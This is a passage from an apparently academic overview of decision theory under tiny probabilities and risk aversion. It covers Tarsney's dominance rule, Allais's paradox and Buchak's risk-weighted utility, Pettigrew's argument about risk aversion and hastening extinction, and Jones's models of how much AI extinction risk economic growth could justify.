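Kosonen discusses cases like this as "Each-We Dilemmas", and considers a repair based on what people can achieve together. If each citizen asks whether the whole group's chance of making a difference is negligible, she will see that it is not and try her key. But this requires a way to decide who belongs to the group. In a large enough universe, $10^{100}$ donors might face Dyson's Wager. If their chances are independent, there is also a good chance that at least one will succeed. If they all count as one group, the reason for ignoring the wager disappears.

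Efforts to prevent human extinction raise the same problem. Suppose the risk is 5 per cent, and a single donor can lower it by only one part in a trillion. Whether she should ignore this reduction under discounting depends on whether she compares the threshold with the total risk or with her effect on it.

| What the agent ignores | The donor's choice | Where this leads |
|---|---|---|
| States in which her gift would make a difference | She ignores the effect of her gift | If all donors reason this way, nobody gives, even if together they could lower the risk to 1 per cent |
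| The best and worst outcomes of each option, up to 1 in 10,000 | She counts the full effect, because extinction is far more probable than the threshold | With a large enough future at stake, the tiny change outweighs any sure good |

Tail discounting therefore avoids the collective failure here, but it does not stop the donor from following the reasoning that made fanaticism seem absurd. It does ignore risks that are small to begin with. An asteroid more than 10 kilometres wide hits the Earth about once every 150 million years, so the chance of an impact in the next century is less than one in a million. If such an impact would kill all 8 billion people now alive, a government could expect to save more than 5,000 lives by removing the danger. But if it used Buffon's threshold, it would treat the chance as zero and spend nothing. If every later government reasoned the same way, there would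 be no defence when an asteroid eventually came.

### Requiring only stochastic dominance

In *Exceeding Expectations*, Tarsney (2018) proposes a weaker rule with no fixed threshold, under which an option is rationally permissible if and only if no other option stochastically dominates it. This seems far too permissive at first, because someone who wants only to save as many lives as possible may choose a 51 per cent chance of saving 10 people over a 50 per cent chance of saving 1,000, since neither option dominates the other.

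The rule becomes much stricter if the agent cares about the total value of the world and is unsure how much value exists apart from her choice. Suppose a doctor could either do nothing or try a treatment with a 50% chance of saving two people and a 50% chance of causing one death. Neither option dominates, because doing nothing is more likely to avoid any loss and the treatment is more likely to save someone.

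Now suppose the doctor cares about the total number of good lives in the universe. For any target total, such as 500 billion, success lifts the total to the target if it would otherwise have been one or two lives short, while failure takes it below the target only if it would otherwise have been exactly on it. Success and failure are equally likely, so the treatment raises the chance of reaching the target if the two totals just below it are together more probable than the target itself. If the doctor's uncertainty is spread widely enough, this is true for every target, so the treatment dominates doing nothing and she must choose it.

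Tarsney shows how close this can come to maximising expected value. In his example, the agent is 95 per cent sure that the value of everything outside her control lies within 500 lives of some central figure, and the probability of more extreme totals falls exponentially. She can do nothing or take a gamble with a 50 per cent chance of causing one death and a smaller chance of saving many people. The last row of the table extends his calculation to a larger prize.

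| Lives saved if the gamble succeeds | Chance needed for a higher expected value | Chance at which the gamble dominates |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 25% | 25.2% |
| 2,000 | 0.025% | 0.30% |
| 2 million | 0.000025% | 0.30% |

The two standards almost agree for the smallest prize but differ for the larger ones, and the second figure cannot fall below 0.30 per cent however large the prize. For low targets, the possible death raises the chance of falling short by about 0.3 per cent of its original value. A prize that arrives with probability $p$ can prevent at most a fraction $p$ of those failures, so $p$ must be larger than 0.3 per cent to offset the increase.

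This gives Pascal a better answer to the mugger. Once his confidence in the promise is below a level set by his uncertainty and the value of his wallet, no larger promise can oblige him to pay. He therefore does not have to claim that his confidence falls in proportion to the reward. He may still pay, because Tarsney's rule makes extreme long shots optional.

The citizens with keys do not have this freedom. A minute is such a small part of a life that, even with the narrow uncertainty in Tarsney's example, a one-in-a-million chance of saving a million people dominates staying at home. Each citizen must therefore try her key, and she doesn't need to consider what the others will do.

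Whether a donor must try to prevent extinction depends on how uncertain she is about the rest of the world. Tarsney considers a range of 500 lives on either side implausibly narrow for someone who cares about total value. If the range were 5 billion lives on either side, with the same shape, a chance of about 1 in 1.7 billion of adding an astronomical number of lives would be enough to dominate saving one person for certain. A donor whose 2,000 dollars bought a one-in-a-billion chance would have to choose it over bednets, but if the money bought only a one-in-a-trillion chance, she could choose either. So, as Kosonen says in *Tiny probabilities of great value*, dominance can sometimes still require fanatical choices.

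The same reasoning applies to an agent whose utility has a ceiling and a floor, as long as more value always gives her more utility. She never prefers a dominated option, so with enough uncertainty about the rest of the world she must follow expected value in ordinary choices. Her preferences can differ from expected value only when the stakes are large compared with that uncertainty.

It may seem odd that uncertainty about distant galaxies could oblige a doctor to treat her patients. If she learned exactly how many good lives there were elsewhere, the treatment would no longer dominate, and she could refuse it. This dependence on distant galaxies is less troubling than the one in bounded utility, because learning more about them could make a required choice optional but could not require the opposite choice.

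A more serious weakness is that the result depends on how quickly probabilities fall for extreme totals. Tarsney's theorem applies when they fall no faster than exponentially, but in a normal distribution (the bell curve) they fall faster. Far enough down the lower tail, a total can be more probable than the two totals below it combined, so the treatment does not dominate, however wide the curve is. The doctor's obligation therefore depends on the probabilities she assigns to totals so extreme that she has almost no evidence about them.

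The rule also gives little guidance to people who do not care about the total value of the world. A doctor who cares only about her own patients, and knows how they will fare if she does nothing, lacks the relevant uncertainty. Tarsney's rule therefore allows her to prefer the 51 per cent chance of saving 10 patients to the 50 per cent chance of saving 1,000.

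## Giving extra weight to bad outcomes

Another objection to expected utility, which applies even when no probability is tiny, is that a rational person may give more weight to worse outcomes than to better ones, even when both are equally likely. The economist Maurice Allais supported this view in 1953 with two pairs of choices.

### Allais's two choices

A lottery has 100 numbered tickets, one of which will win. The table gives the usual version of Allais's gambles, with dollars in place of his francs.

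| | Tickets 1–89 | Tickets 90–99 | Ticket 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gamble A | 1 million | 5 million | nothing |
| Gamble B | 1 million | 1 million | 1 million |
| Gamble C | nothing | 5 million | nothing |
| Gamble D | nothing | 1 million | 1 million |

Most people prefer B to A, because B makes them millionaires for certain. They also prefer C to D, because a 10 per cent chance of 5 million seems better than an 11 per cent chance of 1 million. No utility function fits both preferences. Let nothing have a utility of 0, and write $u_1$ and $u_5$ for the utilities of 1 million and 5 million. Then

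$$B\succ A:\quad u_1>0.89u_1+0.10u_5,\quad\text{so}\quad 0.11u_1>0.10u_5,$$

$$C\succ D:\quad 0.10u_5>0.11u_1.$$

The two results contradict each other. A and B pay the same as each other on tickets 1 to 89, and so do C and D. On the other eleven tickets, A pays the same as C, and B the same as D. Someone who ignores what two gambles have in common, as the independence axiom requires, must therefore choose either A and C or B and D.

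In 1979 the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky gave 72 people a version of Allais's problem with smaller, hypothetical sums. In the first choice, 82 per cent preferred a sure 2,400 Israeli pounds to a gamble with a 33 per cent chance of 2,500, a 66 per cent chance of 2,400 and a 1 per cent chance of nothing. In the second, 83 per cent preferred a 33 per cent chance of 2,500 to a 34 per cent chance of 2,400.

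A common choice can still be a mistake. According to the BSPS review of Lara Buchak's 2013 book *Risk and Rationality*, transitivity is probably false as a description of how people choose, but has much more in its favour as a demand of rationality. Savage admitted that he first gave the usual answers to Allais's problem, but after setting out the gambles in a table by ticket number, he decided that his preference in the second pair was an error. Many people who study the same table keep their original preferences, so both positions need an argument.

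### Buchak's rule

Buchak's risk-weighted expected utility would make Allais's preferences rational. In *Risk and Rationality*, another review of the book, Briggs (2015) explains that Buchak offers a rival account of ideal rationality, not a description of human behaviour.

To apply the rule, we order a gamble's outcomes from worst to best and start with the utility of the worst, which the agent is sure to get at least. We then add each step up to the next outcome, multiplied by a weight that depends on her chance of doing at least that well. With utilities $u_1\le u_2\le\cdots\le u_n$,

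$$REU=u_1+\sum_{i=2}^{n} r\big(P(\text{at least }u_i)\big)\,(u_i-u_{i-1}).$$

The risk function $r$ turns probabilities into weights, with $r(0)=0$ and $r(1)=1$. If $r(p)=p$, the formula gives ordinary expected utility. If $r$ is convex (its graph gets steeper as $p$ rises), the agent gives less weight to improvements she is unlikely to get.

In Buchak, in *Revisiting Risk and Rationality*, the agent with $r(p)=p^2$ is called Rhoda. For a coin flip that gives her a utility of 100 or 0, she starts from 0 and adds the step of 100 with a weight of $0.5^2$:

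$$0+0.25\times100=25.$$

A coin flip that pays 100 or nothing has an expected utility of 50. With this risk function, the value of any gamble equals the average result of playing it twice, independently, and keeping the worse outcome. Two flips both pay 100 only a quarter of the time, so the coin flip's value is 25.

Now suppose 1 million dollars has a utility of 1 for Rhoda, and 5 million a utility of 2. Her values for Allais's gambles are

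$$A=0.99^2\times1+0.10^2\times1=0.9901,\qquad B=1,$$

$$C=0.10^2\times2=0.02,\qquad D=0.11^2\times1=0.0121.$$

She prefers B to A and C to D, as most people do. She has these preferences whenever 5 million has between 1.21 and 2.99 times the utility of 1 million. Ticket 100 lowers the value of A to her more than that of C because it is the only ticket in A that leaves her below a million, whereas in C she will probably get nothing anyway.

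This success depends on treating the million as a fixed outcome. Thoma and Weisberg (2019), in *No escape from Allais*, object that Buchak's theory applies only in the "grand world" setting, where outcomes include everything the agent cares about. They argue that the theory has difficulty accommodating the usual Allais preferences in that setting. A millionaire may still fall ill or lose her family, so even gamble B is not a sure thing. Suppose luck in the rest of Rhoda's life follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, the same as the utility of a million dollars. If we include this luck in the outcomes, A becomes better than B by about 0.06. Buchak (2017), in *Replies to Commentators*, responded to an earlier version of the objection, but Thoma and Weisberg find technical and philosophical problems with both of her replies.

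### Curved utility and curved weights

Anna's choices between gambles could not show whether extra money did her less good or she disliked risk itself. Buchak's theory separates the two. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, two people prefer one cup of coffee to a coin flip for two cups or none. One cannot tolerate a second cup, so her utility function is concave. The other would enjoy both cups equally but does not want to risk having none, so her risk function is convex. Concave utility lowers the value of the second cup wherever it occurs, while the convex risk function lowers only the weight on the chance of getting it.

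The difference matters for Rabin's argument about small bets. A person who values every dollar equally and has $r(0.5)=0.47$ refuses a coin flip to lose 100 dollars or win 110. But she will risk losing 1,000 dollars on a coin flip if she could win more than about 1,128, so her caution does not grow absurdly with the stakes. That is an advantage over concave utility, though Safra and Segal's results limit it.

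### Can expected utility absorb the difference?

A defender of expected utility can count regret as part of the outcome. This would make Allais's preferences consistent with independence, as it did Clara's. Pettigrew (2020), in *Risk, rationality and expected utility theory*, argued more generally that the orthodox theory can accommodate every preference that Buchak's theory allows. He does this by giving each outcome a new utility that depends on the gamble in which it occurs.

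Buchak replies that these new utilities do not correspond to anything recognisable in the agent's preferences. Suppose Rhoda faces utilities of 3, 5 and 6 with probabilities of 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4. The gamble is worth 4.14 to her. Pettigrew's method changes the three utilities to 5.1, 5.5 and 2.4, so that their ordinary expectation is also 4.14. The best outcome now has the lowest number, although she would choose it if she could have any of the three for certain. Subtracting 3 from the original utilities should make no difference, since the zero point is arbitrary. But the method then gives 0, 2.2 and 1.2, which puts the outcomes in a different order.

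Pettigrew also argued that an expected utility maximiser estimates the value of her options more accurately. Suppose the options are a bet that pays 100 if a coin lands heads and nothing otherwise, the same bet on tails, and a sure 50. Rhoda values them at 25, 25 and 50, while an expected utility maximiser values each at 50. However the coin lands, Rhoda's squared errors add up to 6,250, against 5,000 for the maximiser. Buchak points out that although Rhoda's estimates are worse in every case, this does not show that she will ever choose an option that is worse in every case. This reply seems sufficient if the 25 only measures how much she wants the bet and is not a forecast of what it will pay.

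### Choices over time

A dealer can still exploit Rhoda. Suppose she holds gamble B, and he announces that if the winning ticket is between 90 and 100, he will offer to swap her million for a 10-in-11 chance of 5 million. At that point the swap would be worth $(10/11)^2\times2\approx1.65$ to her, more than the million, so she would accept. But planning now to accept amounts to choosing gamble A, which she likes less than B. She would therefore pay the dealer a small fee to withdraw the offer, even though she is free to refuse it.

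Buchak holds that Rhoda can be rational over time either by making a plan and keeping to it (resolute choice) or by predicting her later choices and planning around them (sophisticated choice). Briggs accepts only the defence based on resolute choice, which has the same drawback for Rhoda as for Clara. Sophisticated choice lets Rhoda act on her preferences throughout, but she pays the dealer.

Briggs adds that Rhoda loses a useful way of simplifying decisions. The 10-in-11 gamble is worth more to her than a million on its own, but replacing the million on tickets 90 to 100 with it makes gamble B worth less to her. So she cannot work out the value of part of a plan once and reuse that value everywhere. Buchak thinks Rhoda can still simplify her decisions in natural ways, but concedes that the criticisms show some drawbacks of the theory.

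Rhoda may even turn down free information. Suppose someone offers to tell her, before she chooses between A and B, whether the winning ticket is above 89. If it is, she will choose A. If it isn't, both gambles pay a million. Accepting the information therefore gives her the same prospects as choosing A, so she would rather refuse it and choose B. Buchak defends this by arguing that free information carries some risk of being misleading. If ticket 100 wins, Rhoda gets nothing only because she learned, truly, that the ticket was above 89 and so chose A. An expected utility maximiser runs the same risk, but thinks the better outcomes on the other ten tickets make up for it.

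### The St Petersburg game with larger prizes

Buchak's rule gives the ordinary St Petersburg game a modest value, even with prizes in units of utility. Rhoda is sure of 2 units, has a 1/2 chance of at least 4, a 1/4 chance of at least 8, and so on. The game is worth

$$2+\tfrac14\times2+\tfrac1{16}\times4+\tfrac1{64}\times8+\cdots=2+\tfrac12+\tfrac14+\tfrac18+\cdots=3.$$

But prizes of 4, 16, 64 and so on make the value infinite again, because each further step up adds 3 units:

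$$4+\tfrac14\times12+\tfrac1{16}\times48+\cdots=4+3+3+\cdots$$

Risk weighting cannot replace a limit on utility. If utility has no upper limit, Menger's construction works against any risk function that gives every positive probability some weight, and an agent with such a function is also a fanatic. Risk weighting does make agents demand larger prizes for long shots. To give up 1 unit for a 1 in $10^{20}$ chance of a prize, Rhoda requires a prize above $10^{40}$ units, while an expected utility maximiser requires only more than $10^{20}$.

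### When extinction is not the worst outcome

Giving extra weight to bad outcomes favours protecting humanity if extinction is the worst that can happen. The technology discussed earlier would probably make every life 2 per cent better but has a 1 per cent chance of killing everyone. It raises expected welfare, but Rhoda would refuse it because, with her weights, it is worth $0.99^2\times1.02\approx0.9997$, less than the present world's 1.

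Some futures could be worse than extinction. Pettigrew (2022), in *Should longtermists recommend hastening extinction rather than delaying it?*, considers a total utilitarian donor, who values a future by its total happiness minus its total suffering. She can do nothing, give to a Happy Future Fund that lowers the risk of extinction by 1 in 100,000, or give to a Quiet End Foundation that raises it by the same amount through peaceful and painless means. The other futures become more or less likely in proportion.

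In Pettigrew's model, one unit of value is a year of extraordinarily happy life. The last two columns show what each future contributes if the donor does nothing, first with ordinary probabilities and then with $r(p)=p^{1.5}$.

| Future | Value | Probability | Part of expected value | Part of risk-weighted value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long and happy | $10^{19}$ | 1 in 100,000 | $10^{14}$ | $3.2\times10^{11}$ |
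| Middling | $10^{11}$ | about 99% | $9.9\times10^{10}$ | $9.9\times10^{10}$ |
| Extinction within a century | $10^4$ | 1% | 100 | 150 |
| Long and miserable | $-10^{19}$ | 1 in 10 million | $-10^{12}$ | $-1.5\times10^{12}$ |

The happy future is a hundred times as likely as the miserable one and dominates the expected value. The risk function cuts the happy future's weight to about a three-hundredth of its probability and raises the miserable future's weight by half. Giving to the Happy Future Fund therefore adds about 1 billion units of expected value but lowers the risk-weighted value by about 9 million. Giving to the Quiet End Foundation yields the highest risk-weighted value.

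This donor is not extraordinarily cautious. Pettigrew compares her with a birdwatcher who enjoys each new species equally and would rather see 35 for certain than take an even chance of seeing 100 or none. In his model, the ranking reverses once the exponent exceeds about 1.41.

### Pettigrew's premises

Pettigrew does not himself conclude that anyone should hasten extinction, and leaves open which premise to reject. His argument has four:

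1. The morally right choice is the one that the correct decision theory requires, given certain attitudes of the chooser and others that morality supplies.
2. The correct decision theory is risk-weighted expected utility.
3. The chooser should use her own beliefs and attitude to risk, but the moral value of each outcome.
4. In our present situation, this combination favours the Quiet End Foundation for anyone who is moderately averse to risk.

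One can reject the link between decision theory and morality by holding that some actions are wrong however good their prospects. For example, we may owe it to earlier generations to carry on, because they made sacrifices for our benefit. Pettigrew replies that they wanted humanity to continue only if it could do so in a good way. This does not answer the objection that no donor has the right to end humanity without people's consent.

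The case for Buchak's rule is too weak to support the argument. Allais's preferences and the birdwatcher's caution suggest at most that a person may use the rule for her own prospects. Anyone who thinks the dealer's offer shows that Rhoda is irrational can keep total utilitarianism, maximise expected value and support the Happy Future Fund.

### Whose attitude to risk?

Letting each donor use her own attitude to risk would give different donors different duties, so Pettigrew offers a stronger argument meant to apply to everyone. In his example, eight climbers are roped together below a dangerous slope. Five would go on and three would turn back, and the leader has no time to consult them. Pettigrew thinks she should turn back, because someone making a choice that might seriously harm people should give extra weight to the more cautious among them. Since many people are cautious, and future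 people probably will be too, even a bold donor might have to support the Quiet End Foundation.

Buchak defends a stricter principle, that anyone choosing for a person whose attitude to risk is unknown should assume the most cautious reasonable attitude. She estimates that giving the worse half of the outcomes five times as much weight as the better half is close to the limit of what is reasonable. She has used this principle to argue for precaution against climate change. Pettigrew thinks the principle is too strict, because a one-in-a-million chance that the person would refuse a risk should not be enough to rule it out.

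Kowalczyk and Venkatesh (2024), in *Risk, Non-Identity, and Extinction*, explain the climbing case differently. On their view, the leader should not expose people to a serious risk of harm without their consent. This also explains why a doctor may perform a risky but promising operation on a patient who agrees to it, without knowing how cautious the patient is in general.

Mogensen (2024), in *Respect for others' risk attitudes and the long-run future*, argues that applying a cautious rule to total welfare does not respect people's attitudes to risk. Suppose Afryea and Beom-seok have the same attitude to risk and both have Allais's preferences. One policy gives Afryea gamble B and Beom-seok gamble C, and another gives Afryea A and Beom-seok D. Both people prefer the first policy. But the two policies pay the same two sums on every ticket, only to different people. The total is therefore the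 same, and Pettigrew's rule ranks the policies equally.

Pettigrew answers that the donor must justify to other people only her choice of risk function, not the final decision. Mogensen finds this unconvincing, because Pettigrew's rule would permit the second policy whatever the risk function. The obvious fix is to evaluate each person's prospects by her own attitude to risk before combining them. But some future people will exist only if humanity survives, and Mogensen denies that a person has any level of welfare in a future where she never exists. If Mogensen is right, these people's prospects have no risk-weighted value to combine.

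Future people's attitudes to risk may also depend on the choice itself. In an example from Kowalczyk and Venkatesh, a woman can have a child now who will grow up cautious and has an even chance of a very happy or a very unhappy life. Or she can wait and have a different child who will grow up bold and is certain to have a satisfactory life. She should wait if she defers to the cautious child's attitude, but not if she defers to the bold child's. So whichever child she has, deferring to that child's attitude implies that she chose wrongly.

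### How much depends on the numbers

Pettigrew reports that with an exponent of 1.5 or more, his result holds for any initial probability of extinction. The result is more sensitive to the probability and value of the other long futures. With an exponent of 1.5, the Happy Future Fund would be best if the miserable future had a probability of 1 in 30 million instead of 1 in 10 million. The Fund would also be best if art, science and other achievements made the happy future three times as valuable without making the miserable one worse.

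The argument therefore relies on a tiny probability of an enormous loss, as the negative form of fanaticism does. A donor who ignored the best and worst outcomes up to a probability of 1 in 10,000 would consider only extinction and the middling future, and would support the Happy Future Fund whatever her risk function. This is a reason to doubt the practical conclusion, but only for people who are willing to ignore small probabilities or limit utility, and both views have drawbacks.

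Even a donor who accepts all four premises may have better ways to prevent a miserable future. Kowalczyk and Venkatesh suggest working directly against dangers such as permanent totalitarianism. If two projects reduce the chance of misery equally, the one that makes good futures more likely is better than the one that makes extinction more likely, whatever the donor's attitude to risk. Pettigrew considers charities that spend part of the money on improving the future if humanity survives. With an exponent of 1.5, the Happy Future Fund soon becomes the better choice. With an exponent of 2, the Quiet End Foundation can be the better choice even if both charities make the happy future eighteen times as likely, and the middling future nine times as likely, relative to the miserable one.

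Kowalczyk and Venkatesh also doubt that a peaceful end is possible, because everyone would have to choose to stop having children. The more likely means, such as weapons for a future war, severe climate change or dangerous AI, could leave survivors in the kind of future the donor wants to avoid.

Nor does aversion to risk always recommend waiting for a better way to avoid it. In another of their examples, civilisations on Earth and on a second planet face a shared 30 per cent chance of dystopia, worth $-100$ on each planet, and a 70 per cent chance of utopia, worth 100 on each. Extinction is worth 0. With Rhoda's weights, the gamble on one planet is worth $-2$, so she would rather prevent it. If humanity ends itself now, the other planet's gamble goes ahead. If it waits, it has an even chance of developing the means to prevent civilisation there too, before ending itself. Waiting gives a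 15 per cent chance of $-100$, a 50 per cent chance of 0 and a 35 per cent chance of 100, which Rhoda values at

$$-100+0.85^2\times100+0.35^2\times100=-15.5.$$

She would therefore choose immediate extinction over a chance to stop the other planet's gamble, although she would stop that gamble at once if she could.

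## How much extinction risk faster growth from AI could justify

Pettigrew's argument depended on futures with a probability of 1 in 100,000 or less. Advanced AI is different because many researchers put the chance that it causes a catastrophe on the scale of human extinction at several per cent or more. Humanity could also take this gamble only once, and everyone would share the result. Faster economic growth is one of the main reasons to take it, so economists have tried to work out how much risk that growth could justify.

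### What researchers estimate

In December 2024, the research group AI Impacts asked AI researchers how likely future advances in AI were to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of humanity. It published the results in September 2026. The median answer was 10 per cent, up from 5 per cent in 2023, and the mean was 18.3 per cent, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian press report. Across three versions of the question, 51 per cent of the researchers gave a probability of at least 10 per cent, and 26 per cent gave at least 25 per cent.

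Researchers disagree widely about the existential risk from AI. Kauk (2026) reports in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* that the middle 90 per cent of their answers in 2023 ranged from 0 to 70 per cent. Kauk also put the question to 241 language models, whose median answer was also 10 per cent. The models probably echo what people have written, including earlier surveys, so this is hardly independent evidence.

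Only about a tenth of the researchers AI Impacts invited in 2024 replied, and those at the leading AI companies were probably under-represented. AI Impacts' *FAQ* responds to some criticisms of the 2023 survey by noting that different wordings got similar answers and that 95 per cent of those who began it reached the last page. Neither fact shows how the people who never began would have answered.

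Some researchers at the leading companies give similar or higher figures. Evan Hubinger, who works on AI safety at Anthropic, puts the chance of human extinction from AI within a decade above 10 per cent, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026). Geoffrey Irving, who has worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, puts the chance of extinction at about half, according to SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*. Irving gave his figure in a series of interviews whose makers admit their sample is not representative.

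These questions also differ in what they count as a catastrophe. The AI Impacts question includes futures in which people survive but permanently lose control, so someone who answers 10 per cent may think extinction less likely than that. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the median expert also gives 10 per cent, but for an AI catastrophe by 2100 that kills more than a tenth of the people alive, assuming rapid AI progress by 2030. None of these figures comes from a record of past cases, but they show that a risk of several per cent is a reasonable number to put into a model.

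### Ten per cent growth at a yearly risk

In *The AI Dilemma*, Jones (2024) asks when society should continue rapid progress in AI and when it should stop. The working-paper version, *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), sets out two models. Both assume that an AI that could transform living standards is also the kind most likely to threaten humanity.

In the simpler model, society decides how many years, $T$, to run an advanced AI. Each year of use raises consumption by a rate $g$ and carries a risk $\delta$ of killing everyone. To keep the mathematics simple, Jones lets all the growth and all the risk arrive at once. Either everyone dies immediately, or everyone consumes $c=c_0e^{gT}$ a year from then on. If death has a utility of 0, the expected utility of running the AI for $T$ years is

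$$EU(T)=e^{-\delta T}\cdot\frac{N}{\rho}\,u\!\left(c_0e^{gT}\right),$$

where $N$ is the population and $\rho$ is the rate at which society discounts the future. Both only scale the total up or down, so neither affects the best choice of $T$. Setting the derivative to zero gives $g\,c\,u'(c)=\delta\,u(c)$, or

$$v(c)=\frac{u(c)}{c\,u'(c)}=\frac{g}{\delta}.$$

The left side is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. It is the utility of living for a year, divided by the utility of an extra dollar to convert it into money, then divided by what a person spends in a year.

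Jones estimates the value of a year of life from what Americans will pay to avoid small risks of death. If 10,000 people would each pay 1,000 dollars to avoid a 1 in 10,000 risk of death, they would together pay 10 million dollars to prevent one expected death. For a 40-year-old with 40 years left, that is 250,000 dollars per year of life. Consumption per person is about 40,000 dollars a year, so a year of life is worth roughly six years of consumption.

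Suppose the AI raises consumption by 10 per cent a year and $\delta$ is 1 per cent. If a year of life is worth six times a year's consumption, another year of use carries a 1 per cent chance of extinction that is equivalent to losing 6 per cent of consumption. The gain is 10 per cent, so society should go ahead. But as people get richer, each further dollar matters less to them and their lives become worth more in money. They should stop when a year of life is worth ten times a year's consumption, because the expected loss then equals the gain.

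When that happens depends on gamma, the curvature of the CRRA utility function. Jones adds a constant to the function so that life today is better than death by the right amount. With present consumption set at 1, the three cases are

$$\begin{aligned}
\gamma=1:&\quad u=6+\ln c, & v&=6+\ln c,\\
\gamma=2:&\quad u=7-\tfrac1c, & v&=7c-1,\\
\gamma=3:&\quad u=6.5-\tfrac{1}{2c^2}, & v&=6.5c^2-0.5.
\end{aligned}$$

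With log utility, $v$ reaches 10 when $\ln c=4, so consumption has to rise about 55-fold. At 10 per cent growth a year this takes 40 years, and the chance of surviving those years is $e^{-0.4}$, or 67 per cent. With a gamma of 2, $v$ equals $7c-1$ and reaches 10 when $c$ is 1.57, so consumption has to rise by only 57 per cent.

| Gamma | Consumption when society stops (today = 1) | Years of AI | Total risk of extinction |
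|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 54.6 | 40 | 33% |
| 2 | 1.57 | 4.5 | 4% |
| 3 | 1.27 | 2.4 | 2% |

If $\delta$ is 2 per cent instead, the extinction risk from another year of use is as bad as losing 12 per cent of consumption, while the year's growth adds only 10 per cent. Society should then stop at once, whatever its gamma. The same is true for any yearly risk above one sixtieth, or about 1.7 per cent. Jones calls the two values of $\delta$ "completely made up". A planner with log utility who cannot tell whether the risk is 1 or 2 per cent does not know whether to accept a one-in-three chance of extinction or none.

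Such a planner may even accept more total risk when the AI is safer per year. Jones does not consider a yearly risk of 0.5 per cent, but under the same formula she would run the AI for 140 years, until consumption was 1.2 million times as high, and accept a 50 per cent total risk of extinction. As the yearly risk approaches zero, the total she accepts rises towards 63 per cent. With a gamma of 2, the total never exceeds about 5.4 per cent, because extra consumption soon adds very little to people's wellbeing.

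The model uses the average American's value of life. Jones notes that poorer people would be more willing to gamble, since extra consumption does them more good. Someone with a gamma of 2 who consumes half as much as the average American values a year of life at only 2.5 times her annual consumption. Even at a yearly risk of 2 per cent, she would run the AI for more than five years and accept a total risk of about 10 per cent. The average American, with the same utility function, would refuse to start at that yearly risk.

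### Infinite consumption

Some economists think that AI could make growth accelerate until consumption becomes infinite in finite time, an event they call a singularity. Jones uses a second model for this. Society either adopts the AI for good or never does, and adoption carries a single, immediate risk $\delta$ that everyone dies. Let $U_{AI}$ be total welfare if the AI works and $U_0$ total welfare without it. Adopting is better if $(1-\delta)U_{AI}>U_0$, so the highest acceptable risk is

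$$\delta^*=1-\frac{U_0}{U_{AI}}.$$

Without the AI, consumption grows by 2 per cent a year and 1 per cent of people die each year, which makes life expectancy 100 years. Future welfare is discounted at an effective rate of 2 per cent a year, of which 1 per cent is the death rate and 1 per cent is time preference less the birth rate.

The case with a gamma of 2 is easy to check by hand. Infinite consumption gives everyone the maximum utility of 7 forever, which is worth $7/0.02=350$ after discounting. Without the AI, utility starts 1 below the maximum. Growth shrinks this shortfall by 2 per cent a year, so it is worth $1/(0.02+0.02)=25$ in total, and $U_0$ is 325. The highest acceptable risk is therefore

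$$\delta^*=\frac{25}{350}=\frac17\times\frac12\approx7.1\%.$$

The 1/7 is the extinction risk society should accept if consumption would otherwise stay at today's level, since infinite consumption would raise utility only from 6 to 7. The 1/2 accounts for ordinary growth, which would close half of the discounted gap anyway. With a gamma of 3, the same calculation gives $1/13\times1/3$, or 2.6 per cent.

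| Gamma | Highest acceptable risk for 10% growth | Highest acceptable risk for infinite consumption |
|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 93% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% |

If gamma is 1 or less, infinite consumption has infinite utility, and society should accept any risk short of certain extinction. Jones finds this unappealing and takes it as a reason to prefer a gamma above 1, for which utility is bounded. But the 93 per cent in the table also comes from a bounded function. With a gamma of 1.01, the maximum utility is 106, far above today's 6. The planner is cautious at a gamma of 2 because she is already at six sevenths of the maximum.

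The acceptable risk therefore changes most over the range of gamma where the evidence is least clear. With a gamma of 1.5, which is not one of Jones's cases, the cutoffs are about 10 per cent for fast growth and 17 per cent for infinite consumption. Elminejad and colleagues' corrected estimates of gamma average 1 in economics and between 2 and 7 in finance. Someone who accepts the surveyed researchers' median risk of 10 per cent should take the gamble if gamma is 1 but refuse it, even for infinite consumption, if gamma is 2 or more.

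### Longer lives

An AI that could speed up growth might also cure cancer and heart disease. If it halved mortality to 0.5 per cent a year, life expectancy would double to 200 years. With infinite consumption as well, the highest acceptable risk rises from 7.1 to 30 per cent for a gamma of 2, and from 2.6 to 27 per cent for a gamma of 3.

Longer lives account for almost all of this increase. If the AI halved mortality but left growth at 2 per cent, Jones's formula would still allow a risk of about 26 per cent with a gamma of 2. Better health isn't subject to the limit on how much utility extra consumption can add, because it adds years of life, which are also what extinction takes away. A summary of Jones's lecture at Markus' Academy, an online series run from Princeton, describes this as trading lives against lives instead of lives against consumption.

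Jones tests whether people who care more about the distant future would accept less risk by lowering the rate of time preference minus the birth rate from 1 per cent to −0.45 per cent. The next table gives the highest extinction risk they would accept in exchange for infinite consumption.

| Gamma | Usual discounting, mortality unchanged | Usual discounting, mortality halved | Less discounting, mortality unchanged | Less discounting, mortality halved |
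|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 93% | 95% | 91% | 99% |
| 2 | 7.1% | 30% | 3.1% | 91% |
| 3 | 2.6% | 27% | 0.9% | 91% |

Without any gain in health, the cutoff falls to zero as the effective discount rate does. If the AI also halves mortality, the cutoff rises to 91 per cent, because the effective discount rate is then 0.55 per cent without the AI and 0.05 per cent with it. A constant level of welfare forever is worth about 182 times its yearly amount at the higher rate and 2,000 times at the lower one, so a one-in-eleven chance of getting it at the lower rate is about as good as getting it for certain at the higher rate.

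These figures depend on how many people there will be. In Jones's calculation, deaths matter only because they reduce the number of people alive. He keeps the birth rate fixed, so lower mortality makes the population grow faster forever. He recognizes this objection and offers another example, in which the same number of people are born each year and each lives twice as long. Without discounting, a utilitarian would accept up to a 50 per cent risk of extinction for these longer lives. But the population in that example also ends up twice as large. If births fell enough to keep the population the same size, longer lives would not raise total welfare, and the cutoff would return to 7.1 per cent.

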